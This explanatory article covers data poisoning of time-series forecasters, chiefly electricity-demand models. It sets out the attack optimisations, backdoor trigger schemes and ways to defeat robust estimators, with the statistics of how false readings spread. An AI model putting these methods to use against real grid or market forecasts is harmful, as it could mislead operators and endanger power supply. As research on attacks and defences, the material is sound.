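# Data poisoning of sequential and time-series models

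## Time-series models and the ways their data can be corrupted

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning model learns from. Most research on it concerns models that classify separate examples, such as photographs or emails. Many models in practical use instead take in a time series, which is a list of measurements in time order, such as hourly electricity demand or the daily price of gas. These models forecast the next values, raise an alarm when the values look wrong, or control the equipment that produces them.

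Each value in a series usually depends on earlier ones (temporal dependence). Demand at 6 p.m., for example, is rarely far from demand at 5 p.m. This dependence could help an attacker, because a model uses each value both as an outcome to learn from and as history for later outcomes, so the effect of a false value can spread. It could also help a defender, who can compare a false value with its neighbours. It is therefore an empirical question whether time-series models are easier to corrupt overall than models of unordered data.

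### A forecaster for hourly demand

Electricity demand is a convenient running example because the records are public. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects hourly figures from 65 balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand equal on the grid in the Lower 48 states. According to *EIA Form 930*, a guide from Catalyst Cooperative, which republishes the data, each authority also forecasts demand for every hour of the next day. A model's horizon is the number of steps ahead it forecasts. A model that runs at midnight and forecasts each hour of the coming day has a horizon of 24 hours.

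A simple and widely used forecaster is the autoregressive model, written AR(d), which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last d values:

$$x_t = \alpha + \theta_1 x_{t-1} + \theta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \theta_d x_{t-d}$$

Here $x_t$ is demand in hour t, $\alpha$ is a constant, and the $\theta$s are the weights. Suppose that d is 2, the constant is zero, the weights are 0.9 and −0.2, and we measure demand in hundreds of megawatt-hours above its usual level. If demand in the last two hours was 5 and then 10, the forecast for the next hour is 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 8. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own forecast as if it were a reading, which forecasters call the recursive method. This gives 0.9 × 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 for the second hour and 3.08 for the third.

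To find the weights, an engineer cuts the past record into training examples called windows, each containing a stretch of history and the stretch of future that follows it. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scheme. The h readings before a time t are the input, the f readings from t onward are the correct answer, and moving t forward one step makes the next window. A year of hourly demand holds 8,760 readings, which yield 8,569 windows if each has a week of history and a day of future. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their readings. The fitting procedure picks the weights that make the errors small over all the windows, often by minimising the sum of the squared errors.

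Many newer forecasters are neural networks that take several variables, called channels, at once. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) describes a load forecaster whose input is a table with one row per past hour and columns for the load, weather data and a time index. A neural network, rather than a weighted sum, turns this table into a forecast. More channels bring more data suppliers, and an attacker could corrupt the data through any of them.

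### The path of one reading

Electricity demand between 5 and 6 p.m. in one authority's area, for example, begins as a physical quantity, the power that homes and factories draw. At this stage, a large customer can change it without any computer skills, by switching equipment on or off.

The authority calculates total demand rather than reading it from a single meter. According to Catalyst Cooperative, it takes the metered output of its generators and subtracts the metered net flow over the lines to its neighbours. Someone who can tamper with a generator's meter, or with a meter on one of those lines, can therefore also change the demand figure.

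In the system that Chao and colleagues describe, substations then send load data over a network to a control centre, which stores and processes the data and passes them to a forecasting server. An intruder on the network could alter the data in transit, and an employee could alter them in storage. Weather data are more exposed because they often come from outside companies over external connections. Chao and colleagues consider them easier to tamper with than the operator's internal measurements, and attack only the weather data. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) had already shown that an attacker could move load forecasts in a chosen direction by falsifying temperatures from online weather services, without any knowledge of the forecasting model.

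In its 2016 instructions, EIA asked authorities to post each hour's demand within ten minutes of the end of the hour, or as soon as they had it during the next hour. A second file, covering the whole previous day, was due by 7 a.m. A forecasting model that runs in the evening therefore has the 6 p.m. figure among its most recent inputs. By the next morning, that figure is also part of the record that someone will later use to train a model.

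More people handle the data after the authorities report it. EIA publishes the figures as supplied, including outliers and gaps. For net generation, Catalyst Cooperative provides the original figures, a version that EIA adjusted for commercial transfers, and another in which EIA removed outliers and filled gaps. For demand, it adds its own estimates where the original values were missing or anomalous. A researcher who downloads the table is trusting the authority, EIA, Catalyst Cooperative and whichever colleague cleans the data last. Any of them, or an intruder in any of their systems, could introduce a false value.

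Ordinary reporting errors would make such an intruder somewhat harder to detect. Catalyst Cooperative warns that one authority may report receiving 100 megawatt-hours from a neighbour that reports sending only 50. For some authorities, mostly small ones, the sum of generation by energy source can differ from the reported total by a factor of ten or more. A rule that discarded every inconsistent figure would also discard figures that no one had tampered with.

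### Goals, knowledge and budget

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The usual terms for the attacker's knowledge appear in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing, but may be able to query the model and see its outputs. A gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Budgets, which restrict the changes an attacker can make, vary more, and may limit the number of values changed, the size of each change, the choice of channels, or the total cost.

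The most direct attack puts false records into the training history before anyone fits the model. Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, imagine the owner of a company who wants a high price for it. The buyer will fit an autoregressive model to the company's quarterly profits. The owner picks a vector of changes $\delta$ to the true series v, the buyer fits weights $\theta^*$ to $v + \delta$, and the owner wants those weights to land as close as possible to a target $\theta_{target}$ that forecasts rising profits:

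$$\min_{\delta} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \theta^* - \theta_{target} \rVert^2$$

This owner knows the full series, how the buyer prepares it and how the buyer fits the model, but can make only a fixed set of permitted changes. Some of these changes don't require forgery, since the owner can reschedule sales from one quarter to the next. On the grid, the equivalent attacker would edit the archive so that next year's model underestimates the evening peak. Other attackers only want to do damage. NIST distinguishes availability attacks, which make a system too unreliable to use, from integrity attacks, which make it produce the errors the attacker wants.

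A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from poisoned data. The attacker inserts a small shape, the trigger, into the history of some training windows and another shape, the target pattern, into the future values that follow, so the model learns to forecast the pattern when it sees the trigger. Liu and colleagues require the attacker to keep forecasts accurate on clean inputs to avoid suspicion. When the trigger is present, the target pattern must appear in the chosen channels at the chosen hours, and the rest of the forecast must remain good. The attacker's budget caps the height of both shapes in each channel in proportion to that channel's standard deviation.

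In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the attacker a different goal, which is to cause costly or unsafe operating decisions in a power grid. They find that the closest match to a preset target pattern does not always do the most harm. The attacker must also evade anomaly detectors and can alter only a limited number of channels. Both teams call their setting black-box, but Liu and colleagues give their attacker the complete training set, which makes the attack gray-box under NIST's definitions.

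Limiting which channels an attacker can alter makes an attack much more realistic. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, criticises an earlier attack called BadTime for needing control of every input variable, when in practice those variables come from many separate sources. An attacker who can falsify a temperature feed usually has no access to the meters on a transmission line. The share of altered data also affects realism. One earlier attack on grid forecasts poisoned a random half of the training samples, which Chen and colleagues consider too many to escape notice. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in live data, so the attacker has to influence the data a second time. The attacker may not need to hack anything to do this. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could create the trigger in a traffic forecaster's data by controlling the flow of cars at an intersection.

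An attacker can also leave the training data alone and feed false recent readings to an already fitted model. Chao and colleagues study an attacker who tries to push the load forecast as far as possible from a reference value by changing only a few weather entries, each by no more than a set amount. They run one version in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model and one in which the attacker can only query it. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, describe different limits on what an attacker can change. A hacker who inflates a website's visitor count with hijacked computers can add up to a fixed number of visits each day but cannot remove real ones. A trader with a store of some commodity has a fixed total to spread over all the days. A paper mill owner who shifts the mill's electricity use has no hard limit but faces higher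 and higher costs as the change grows.

Some models keep learning as new data arrives, so an attacker can corrupt them gradually. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) pointed out in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* that most earlier work on poisoning had assumed a fixed training set. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the learner as a rule that computes the next model from the current model and the newest data point. In their setup, the attacker knows this rule, the starting model and all the data so far. The attacker intercepts each point and may replace it, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The goal may be to pull the model toward a chosen one, push it away from a good one, or plant a backdoor.

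Zhang and colleagues assume that every data point is drawn independently from the same distribution, so the points arrive one after another but their order carries no information. When operators refit a demand forecaster every night, its data arrive as a stream and are also temporally dependent, so results about streams alone do not automatically apply.

Finally, an attacker can change what the sensors measure while every sensor stays accurate. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, call this a state attack. In their model of the environment, each new value depends on the last few values and a random shock, and the attacker adds a push to that shock. The push then affects later values just as a natural shock would. The attacker wants the forecasts to follow a chosen path, with a penalty that grows with the square of the push.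 Chen and Zhu consider one attacker who knows both the environment and the forecaster, and another who initially knows neither and has to estimate them from observations.

Statisticians distinguish between additive and innovation outliers. An additive outlier is a false reading that leaves the underlying process unchanged. If a faulty meter adds 500 megawatt-hours to one hour's reading, true demand in the next hour is unaffected. An innovation outlier is a real shock that also affects later values. The paper mill case falls between the two, because the owner really does use more power, but the 2016 formula adds each day's change to that day alone, as if it were a false record.

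### Editing a finished record, or acting hour by hour

Chen and Zhu call an attack "batch" if the attacker acts once, even if that action changes many values, and "sequential" if the attacker acts repeatedly over time. A batch attacker who edits last year's demand archive can look at the whole year, test changes on a copy and keep the set that works best. A sequential attacker who falsifies live readings has to choose the 6 p.m. figure before the 7 p.m. figure exists.

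Other things being equal, an attacker who must choose changes as the data arrives is weaker than one who sees all the data first. In 2016, Alfeld and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees all the past values before changing any of them, and noted that an attacker who must choose day by day can do no better. Some research on streams used an intermediate case, which Zhang and colleagues call the clairvoyant attacker, who acts in order but already knows all the data to come. Without that knowledge, the attacker faces a planning problem. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) describes this attacker as having to predict future data and future states of the model, including the effects of the attacker's own earlier changes.

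In return, the step-by-step attacker can watch how the victim responds and adjust. Zhang and colleagues think this could make streaming attacks more dangerous than batch ones. They also compare an attacker who knows the distribution of the data with one who only estimates it from n past observations. When the data can take a finite number of values, they prove that the second attacker's disadvantage is, with high probability, at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof assumes the independent draws mentioned above, so the guarantee does not directly apply to demand, which depends on the previous day's demand and on the season.

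### Where poisoning and evasion overlap

The standard classification groups attacks by the stage at which they occur. In NIST's taxonomy, poisoning happens during training, and evasion happens after deployment, when an attacker modifies the model's inputs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. For time series, the corresponding terms are training-time poisoning and inference-time attack.

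A single false reading can attack both a demand model's live input and its training data. A false 6 p.m. reading can distort tonight's forecast, and it can also distort the model itself if the operators refit it next month on data that include the reading. The two kinds of attack are usually easy to distinguish for photographs, because the pictures in the training set are different from the ones users later submit. Revisions to archived demand data complicate the distinction further. A correction may remove a false live reading before it reaches any training set, and a dishonest correction may replace a true reading with a false one.

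NIST gives an example of this from industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on data from normal operation because the plant's signals drift over the months. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while operators collect this data can teach the detector to accept them, so a real attack later goes unnoticed. NIST classifies this as poisoning, which fits the damage to the detector, although the attacker causes it by sending false readings to a plant in operation. Backdoor attacks also involve both training and deployment, and NIST describes them as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

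A paper's title is a poor guide to whether its attack is poisoning. "Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models" (Alfeld et al., 2016), which brought the term to these models, assumes a forecaster with a "fixed, known model" and an attacker who changes only the recent values fed into it. Under NIST's classification, this is evasion. In 2019 Alfeld and colleagues themselves called it a deployment-time attack, in contrast to their new training-time attack. A practical test is whether the forecasts recover once the false readings have dropped out of the model's recent history. If they do, the attack worked at inference time, but if the weights are still wrong, it was poisoning.

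Official guidance also only partly covers forecasting models. NIST calls its taxonomy independent of the type of data, but its list of the most common types includes images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tabular data, and omits time series of measurements.

### The static classifier as a comparison

A static classifier labels separate examples, such as photographs, whose order does not matter. Zhao and colleagues sort poisoning attacks on these classifiers by whether the attacker changes the labels, the inputs or both. BadNets, a 2017 attack that NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack, changed both inputs and labels. It added a small patch to some of the training images and gave those images a label the attacker chose, so the classifier learned to give that label to any image with the patch.

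In a training set of 50,000 photographs, altering one leaves the others unchanged, so a poisoning budget of 1 per cent means exactly 500 corrupted examples. The photographs are also independent of one another, so an inspector cannot use one to predict what the next should show. An image classifier outputs one label from a fixed list, so a targeted attack on a given picture either produces the intended label or fails. A forecast, by contrast, is a series of numbers, which can be slightly wrong at one hour and badly wrong at another. *TimeGuard* recounts that the first backdoor attacks on time series targeted models that assign a single label to a whole recording, such as a physiological signal, so success still depended on one label.

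## Theory: how one false value spreads through the training data

A false demand reading appears in many training examples, whereas an altered photograph is only one, because the engineer cuts the demand record into overlapping windows before fitting a model. A false reading does not necessarily ruin every example that contains it, so the number of affected examples and the damage to the fitted weights need separate treatment. The mathematics of both is fairly complete for linear models. Much of it comes from statisticians of the 1970s and 1980s who were concerned with faulty data rather than attackers.

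### From a series to a table

In their 2019 paper, Alfeld and colleagues illustrate the cutting step with a series of six values, a, b, c, d, e and f, and an autoregressive model of order 2. Each row of the training table holds one value to predict (the target) and the two values before it (the features):

| Target | One step earlier | Two steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| f | e | d |
| e | d | c |
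| d | c | b |
| c | b | a |

A table in which the same value recurs along each diagonal is a Hankel matrix, so this step is called the Hankel transformation. Changing c alters three of the four rows, because c is the target in the bottom row and a feature in the two rows above it.

The six values fill twelve cells, but an attacker who edits the series can choose only six numbers. Earlier attacks on linear regression altered only the features or only the targets. Neither kind works on this table, because changing c in the target column also changes it in the feature columns.

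With a model of order d, a value away from the ends of the record enters d + 1 rows, once as a target and d times as a feature. Neural forecasters often predict several steps at once, so their windows have a history of $L_{in}$ values and a future of $L_{out}$ values. A window contains a given value if it starts at that value or at any of the $L_{in} + L_{out} - 1$ positions before it. One value therefore enters $L_{in} + L_{out}$ windows, which is 24 for a model with 12 steps of history and 12 of future, and 192 for one with 96 of each. A run of m consecutive values overlaps $L_{in} + L_{out} + m - 1$ windows.

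The demand forecaster that uses a week of hourly readings to predict the next day also has windows of 192 hours. A single false hour appears in 168 of them as history and in 24 as an outcome to learn. That one hour is 0.011 per cent of the year's readings, but it appears in 2.2 per cent of the year's 8,569 windows. Forty-five false hours, one every 192 hours, would put a false value in every window of the year. Each window would still contain about 191 true readings, and the fitted model might give the false one hardly any weight.

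The overlap also constrains the attacker. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) criticises attacks on forecasters that optimise the changes to each sample independently. Two samples can then have different false values for the same timestamp, which no single falsified record could produce. The same objection applies to poisoning experiments that cut the windows first and then alter a random selection of them. Such an attack would require access to the training table itself, and a defender could detect it by comparing neighbouring windows.

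### Steering the weights

The company owner who wants the buyer's weights to land near a target has to solve one optimisation problem inside another, because the buyer fits the weights to whatever series the owner supplies. With least-squares fitting, the full problem is

$$\min_{\delta \in C} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \theta^* - \theta_{target} \rVert^2 \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X_{v+\delta}\,\theta - y_{v+\delta} \rVert^2$$

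As before, v is the true series and $\delta$ the vector of changes. C is the set of permitted changes, and X and y are the feature and target columns of the table built from the altered series. Trying every possible $\delta$ is hopeless, so Alfeld and colleagues work out which small change to the series would bring the weights closer to the target, and repeat. The chain rule of calculus splits that calculation into three factors, where $\ell$ is the attacker's loss and D the whole table:

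$$\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell = (\theta^* - \theta_{target})^{\top} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial D} \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial \delta}$$

The difference on the left is how far the weights are from the target. The middle factor measures how the fitted weights respond to each cell of the table. The factor on the right records which cells each reading fills. For the six-value series, it is a grid of zeros and ones with twelve rows and six columns, and the column for c has three ones. Multiplying the three factors gives six slopes, one per reading. After each step, the attacker refits the weights and, if the changes exceed the budget, replaces them with the nearest set of changes within it.

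Because the factors are separate, the formula for the middle one under a given fitting method also works with other ways of preparing the data, such as adding a constant term or powers of the original values.

With a single weight the calculation is short enough to write out. In an AR(1) model without a constant, the least-squares estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_t x_t\, x_{t-1}}{\sum_t x_{t-1}^2}$$

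and a small change to the reading at time s moves it at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial x_s} = \frac{x_{s-1} + x_{s+1} - 2\hat\theta x_s}{\sum_t x_{t-1}^2}$$

The term $x_{s-1}$ comes from the row in which the reading is the target, and the rest of the numerator comes from the row in which it is the feature. If the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour stays the same over time) and follows the model with normally distributed shocks, each neighbour of $x_s$ is on average $\theta x_s$. The numerator therefore averages about zero, and small random errors tend to cancel. An attacker who can see the series can avoid this cancellation by raising the readings where the slope is positive and lowering them where it is negative.

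In a series of 100 values with variance 1 and a true weight of 0.8, changes with a total size of 0.25 (the square root of the sum of their squares) move the estimated weight by about 0.02 if they are arranged in the best way. Random changes of the same total size typically move it by about 0.002. An attacker who knows the series can therefore move the estimate about ten times as far here, but the effect is still small.

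Alfeld and colleagues report much larger movements in their experiment. They drew 100 random stationary models of order 7, generated a series of 100 values from each, and fitted the weights. For every series they chose 150 target models, 50 at each of three distances from the fitted model (1.294, 1.399 and 1.514). These distances were the 5th, 25th and 50th percentiles of the distances between the fitted models, so the farthest targets were about as far from the fitted model as a model fitted to another random series would typically be. They set four budgets for the total size of the changes.

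The paper gives the results as losses, which are half of a squared distance. Doubling each mean loss and taking the square root turns it back into a typical distance between the poisoned weights and the target:

| Budget | Target starts at 1.294 | Target starts at 1.399 | Target starts at 1.514 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
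| 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.08 |

Alfeld and colleagues subtract the loss of 0.393 from the distance of 1.294 and conclude that the smallest budget shifts the model by 0.911. If the loss is first converted to a distance, the weights end up about 0.41 closer to the target, which is 31 per cent of the way. For the farthest targets, the figure is 21 per cent.

The units also explain most of why the loss grows much faster than the starting distance, a result that surprises Alfeld and colleagues and makes them suspect an unknown phenomenon. Without any attack, a loss based on squared distance would already rise from 0.84 to 0.98 to 1.15 across the three groups. An attack with the smallest budget lowers these losses by 0.44, 0.41 and 0.42, nearly the same amount each time.

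It is harder to explain why larger budgets add so little. For small changes, the weights should move roughly in proportion to the budget, but a budget of 0.25 brings them 0.41 closer to the nearest targets, and a budget eight times as large adds only another 0.12. Models with seven weights can be more sensitive than the AR(1) example, but that alone would not make the gains flatten so early. The paper has no run with a budget of zero, which would have confirmed the starting distances, so the exact sizes are less certain than the method. Alfeld and colleagues also did not attack a regression on independent rows for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether the overlap made the attack easier.

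### False readings and real shocks

It matters a great deal whether an extreme value really occurred or was a recording error. Peña (1990), in *Measuring Influence in Dynamic Regression Models*, credits the distinction between additive and innovation outliers to a 1972 paper by Fox. Martin (1984), in *A review of some aspects of robust inference for time series*, defines both models formally. Let $x_t$ be the true process and $y_t$ the recorded value. With additive outliers, $y_t = x_t + v_t$, where the error $v_t$ is zero except at a small share of times. With innovation outliers, the record is accurate, so $y_t = x_t$, but the random shocks that drive $x_t$ are occasionally huge.

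In the earlier AR(1) series, with a weight of 0.8 and 100 values of variance 1, the numerator of the least-squares formula is about 80 and the denominator about 100, which gives an estimate of about 0.8. Suppose someone replaces one reading with a false value of 10 where the neighbouring values are near zero. The numerator barely changes, because it sums the products of neighbouring values. The denominator includes the square of the false value, so it rises by about 100, and the estimate falls to about 80/200, or 0.4.

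A real shock of 10 at the same point carries over into the next values, which are about 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on. The shock and the values after it add 278 to the denominator and 222 to the numerator, so the estimate is 302/378, which is still 0.8.

Each row can be plotted as a point, with the earlier value on the horizontal axis and the later one on the vertical axis. The fitted weight is the slope of a line through the origin. The false reading creates two stray points. The one at (0, 10) is directly above the origin, so it doesn't affect the slope. The one at (10, 0) is far to the right and lowers the slope. The real shock also produces the point at (0, 10), but its other points, such as (10, 8) and (8, 6.4), lie on the true line. In *High Breakdown Unit Root Tests*, Lucas proves the general result that, for a single shock in mid-series, the least-squares estimate tends to the true value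 as the shock grows without limit.

A forecaster with a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.8 underestimates persistence. If demand is 10 units above normal, it predicts that demand will be 4 units above normal in the next hour, when the right forecast is 8.

The error can also change a qualitative conclusion. Economists often test whether a series has a unit root, meaning a weight of exactly 1, so that the series wanders without tending to return to a usual level. In the standard Dickey–Fuller test, a strongly negative statistic is evidence against a unit root. Lucas shows that one extreme additive outlier pushes the statistic toward $-\sqrt{T-1}$ for a series of T values. With 100 values that is about −10, far beyond the usual threshold of roughly −2. An analyst would wrongly conclude that a wandering price series reverts to a mean. After a real shock, the test may or may not reject a unit root,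 depending on the true weight and the length of the series.

The false reading of 10 was ten standard deviations from the mean, so a simple range check would catch it. A value of 3 in the same place would lower the estimated weight only to 80/109, or 0.73. Ten such values, spread out among near-zero neighbours, would lower it to about 0.42. The drop depends on the sum of the squared errors relative to the size of the record. In a full year of hourly data, one false reading of 10 would lower the weight from 0.80 to 0.79, and halving it would take about 88 such readings, again 1 per cent of the total.

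However, range checks can miss some outliers. Martin defines an outlier in a time series as a value far from what the past values predict, and points out that it can be modest on the scale of the whole series. For example, a reading at 4 a.m. might equal a normal evening peak.

Peña's study of a gas furnace measures the effect of single observations in real data. The model predicts carbon dioxide concentration from the gas feed rate, using 99 observations taken 27 seconds apart. To measure the influence of one observation, Peña treats it as missing, fills the gap with the best estimate from all the other values and refits the model. Deleting a row of the table would not remove the observation, because the same value would remain in other rows. Observation 90, an additive outlier with a recorded value of 54.5 against an estimate of 52.15, had by far the largest influence. Without it, the main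 autoregressive weight in the model's error term rose from 0.77 to 0.88, so the outlier had been pulling that weight toward zero, as the AR(1) example suggests. But the shift was about as large as the weight's statistical uncertainty, and Peña judged the effect on the model small.

### Influence under rare contamination

A single worked example depends on where the false value lands. Martin and Yohai (1986), in *Influence Functionals for Time Series*, describe the average effect of a steady trickle of bad values. Their recorded series is

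$$y_t^{\gamma} = (1 - z_t^{\gamma})\,x_t + z_t^{\gamma}\,w_t$$

where $x_t$ is the true process, $w_t$ the contaminating one, and $z_t^{\gamma}$ a switch that equals 1 with a small probability of about $\gamma$. Let $T(\gamma)$ be the estimate that an endless record of this kind would produce. The influence functional is its rate of change as the contamination shrinks to nothing:

$$IF = \lim_{\gamma \to 0} \frac{T(\gamma) - T(0)}{\gamma}$$

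Statisticians already had a similar tool for independent data, Hampel's influence curve, which measures the effect of a vanishingly small share of bad data with a given value. In a time series, the effect also depends on how the bad values are arranged. They can occur singly or in patches of consecutive values, and the two arrangements can have opposite effects.

Li, Zheng and colleagues, in *Outlier Impact Characterization for Time Series Data* (2021), work out the AR(1) case for patches of k consecutive bad values. When both processes have a mean of zero, it comes to

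$$IF = -\frac{\theta}{k} + \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho - \theta\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true values, $\tau^2$ the variance of the false ones, and $\rho$ the correlation between consecutive false values. Li and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, but calculating it directly from the variances and covariances gives the version above, which also agrees with the worked example.

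For isolated errors, k is 1 and the formula reduces to $-\theta(1 + \tau^2/\sigma^2)$, so the estimate always moves toward zero. With a weight of 0.8 and errors ten times the normal spread, the influence is about −81. Contaminating one reading in a thousand should therefore lower the weight by about 0.08, and the exact drop is 0.07. At one in a hundred, the straight-line prediction for the weight is roughly zero, but the exact value is 0.39. The influence functional is therefore reliable only for very rare contamination.

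For long patches, the formula approaches $(\rho - \theta)\,\tau^2/\sigma^2$, and its sign depends on the pattern of the false values. If a faulty meter sticks at a random false level for days at a time, $\rho$ is 1 and the weight rises. If the false values alternate between high and low, $\rho$ is −1 and the weight falls more than twice as fast as with isolated errors. If the false values have the same correlation as the true ones, the effect vanishes.

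Patches can also do harm even when no single value is unusual. Suppose the false values alternate in sign but have the same mean and variance as the true ones, so that a histogram of the record looks normal. Replacing 10 per cent of the readings with long patches of this kind lowers the weight from 0.80 to 0.62. Li and colleagues suggest finding out what a model is sensitive to by searching for the most damaging contamination that matches the true series in mean and variance.

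Because a neural network may have millions of weights to track, rather than the one in the formula, Li and colleagues propose a single measure, the sensitivity of the average forecast to contamination. This is much easier to interpret, but it can miss errors in the weights. In a linear model whose true and false values both average zero, the average forecast stays at zero however wrong the weights become.

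These calculations assume that the false values are independent of the true ones. This is reasonable for a broken sensor but not for an attacker who reads the data first, as the attacker in Alfeld and colleagues' experiment does. The influence functional is therefore better for describing the average damage from a given pattern than for bounding what a well-informed attacker can do.

### When an estimate stops carrying information

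For independent data, the usual measure of how much bad data makes an estimator useless is the breakdown point. Hampel defined it in 1971 as the share of contamination that can push an estimate beyond all bounds, or to the edge of its possible range. A single extreme value can move an average arbitrarily far, so the average has a breakdown point of zero, while the median's is one half.

Genton explains in *Breakdown-point for Spatially and Temporally Correlated Observations* (2003) why this definition fails for time series. The weight of a stationary AR(1) model lies between −1 and 1. One extreme false reading drives the least-squares estimate to 0, whatever the true weight was. The estimate then contains no information about the series, but it is in the middle of its range. A patch of m equal and enormous errors drives the estimate to (m − 1)/m, and a patch that alternates in sign drives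 it to −(m − 1)/m. Reaching the edge of the range would take a patch as long as the record. By this definition, least squares would have a breakdown point close to 100 per cent, although one false reading is enough to make the estimate uninformative.

Genton and Lucas proposed a replacement definition of breakdown in 2000. They consider the values the estimation error could take across all possible clean series. When the data are usable, there are infinitely many such values, because different clean series give different estimates. The breakdown point is the smallest share of contamination that leaves only finitely many. By this definition, least squares for AR(1) has a breakdown point of zero, because one extreme outlier always produces an estimate of 0.

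The new definition also lowers the breakdown point of methods designed to resist bad data. Least median of squares chooses the line with the smallest median squared error, and in ordinary regression it tolerates bad values in nearly half the rows. For an AR(1) model with isolated extreme errors, Genton gives a breakdown point of 22.1 per cent of the readings. Part of the drop occurs because each bad reading spoils two rows, which alone would lower the breakdown point from 50 per cent to 25.

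The rest arises because a weight of zero can give a smaller median error than the true weight. When 22.1 per cent of the readings are false at random, only 61 per cent of rows contain two genuine values, and the true weight predicts well only in those rows. A weight of zero ignores the earlier value, so it needs only the target to be genuine, which is the case in 78 per cent of rows. Zero predicts less accurately in clean rows, but it can be used in more rows. If the true weight is 0.734, the two median errors are equal at this level of contamination, and with more false readings zero has the smaller one. For other true weights, the method fails at a lower level of contamination.

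### Scattered errors and blocks

The same counting works for any order d. If an attacker falsifies m readings that are more than d steps apart, no row contains two of them, so they spoil m(d + 1) rows. If the m readings are consecutive, their rows overlap and they spoil only m + d. In a long record, scattered errors in a share $\varepsilon$ of the readings therefore put a false value in a share of about $\varepsilon(d+1)$ of the rows.

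A robust regression that treats rows as separate examples can at best cope with bad values in just under half of them. Its protection runs out when

$$\varepsilon(d+1) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{2(d+1)}$$

Well-spaced false readings spoil half the training rows when they make up 25 per cent of the readings for an AR(1) model, 6.25 per cent for a model of order 7 and 2 per cent for one of order 24. For example, a demand model of order 24 uses the previous day's hourly readings. If it is fitted to a year of data, about 175 well-spaced false hours would spoil half its rows, but a single block of false hours would have to last 4,344 hours, or six months, to do the same. Errors that fall at random do slightly less damage than well-spaced ones because some land in the same row, so they would have to affect about 2.7 per cent of this model's readings.

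Some robust methods tolerate less contamination to begin with. Lucas discusses generalised M-estimators, which tolerate bad values in at most about one row in p + 1, where p is the number of features. In an autoregression each false reading spoils p + 1 rows, so by the same count the tolerance is one reading in $(p+1)^2$, or one in 64 for a model of order 7. Martin calls ordinary M-estimators, which limit the influence of large prediction errors but not of false features, "hopelessly bad" for autoregressions with additive outliers.

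Corrupting more than half the rows removes a worst-case guarantee but does not necessarily ruin the model, because a row with one slightly wrong feature out of 24 still contains useful information. False values also multiply only when the series is cut into rows. A method that finds and repairs them before building the table has to deal with 175 values in the demand example, rather than 4,375 rows.

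Scattered errors affect more rows than a block with the same number of false values, but a block gives the attacker more control over what the model learns. Scattered errors produce rows that mix one false value with d true ones, which the attacker doesn't choose. A block of m false readings that is longer than d produces m − d rows in which every value is false, so the attacker can make them all follow one invented rule. Backdoor attacks on neural forecasters need this kind of control because both the trigger and the target pattern are runs of consecutive values. A one-day block affects only 215 of the year's 8,569 windows, compared with 4,608 for 24 well-separated hours, but it can contain a complete false pattern.

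## Theory: how a false reading spreads through forecasts

A false reading can also distort forecasts without changing a model's weights. In recursive forecasting, each forecast becomes an input to the next, so an error in the 6 p.m. demand figure can reach the midnight forecast even if the model looks back only two hours.

### One reading, several forecasts

In 2016, Alfeld and colleagues illustrated recursive forecasting with a model of order 2 that predicts Wednesday, Thursday and Friday from Monday and Tuesday. The weights are 0.5 on the previous day and −0.6 on the day before that. Suppose someone raises Tuesday's reading by 1:

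| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.74 |
| Tuesday raised by 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | −1.35 | −1.215 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.475 |

Wednesday's forecast rises by 0.5, the weight on the previous day. Thursday's forecast uses both Tuesday's reading and Wednesday's forecast, so it changes by −0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.35. Friday's forecast uses only the forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday, which are both wrong, so it changes by 0.5 × (−0.35) − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.475, which is almost as large as the error on Wednesday.

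Because the model is linear, a given error in one reading changes each forecast by a fixed amount, whatever the true readings were, and the effects of several false readings add up. For example, raising Monday's reading by 1 would change the three forecasts by −0.6, −0.3 and 0.21.

To get the general rule, put the last two values in a column and write one step of forecasting as a matrix multiplication:

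$$\begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ x_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = S \begin{pmatrix} x_{t-1} \\ x_t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -0.6 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

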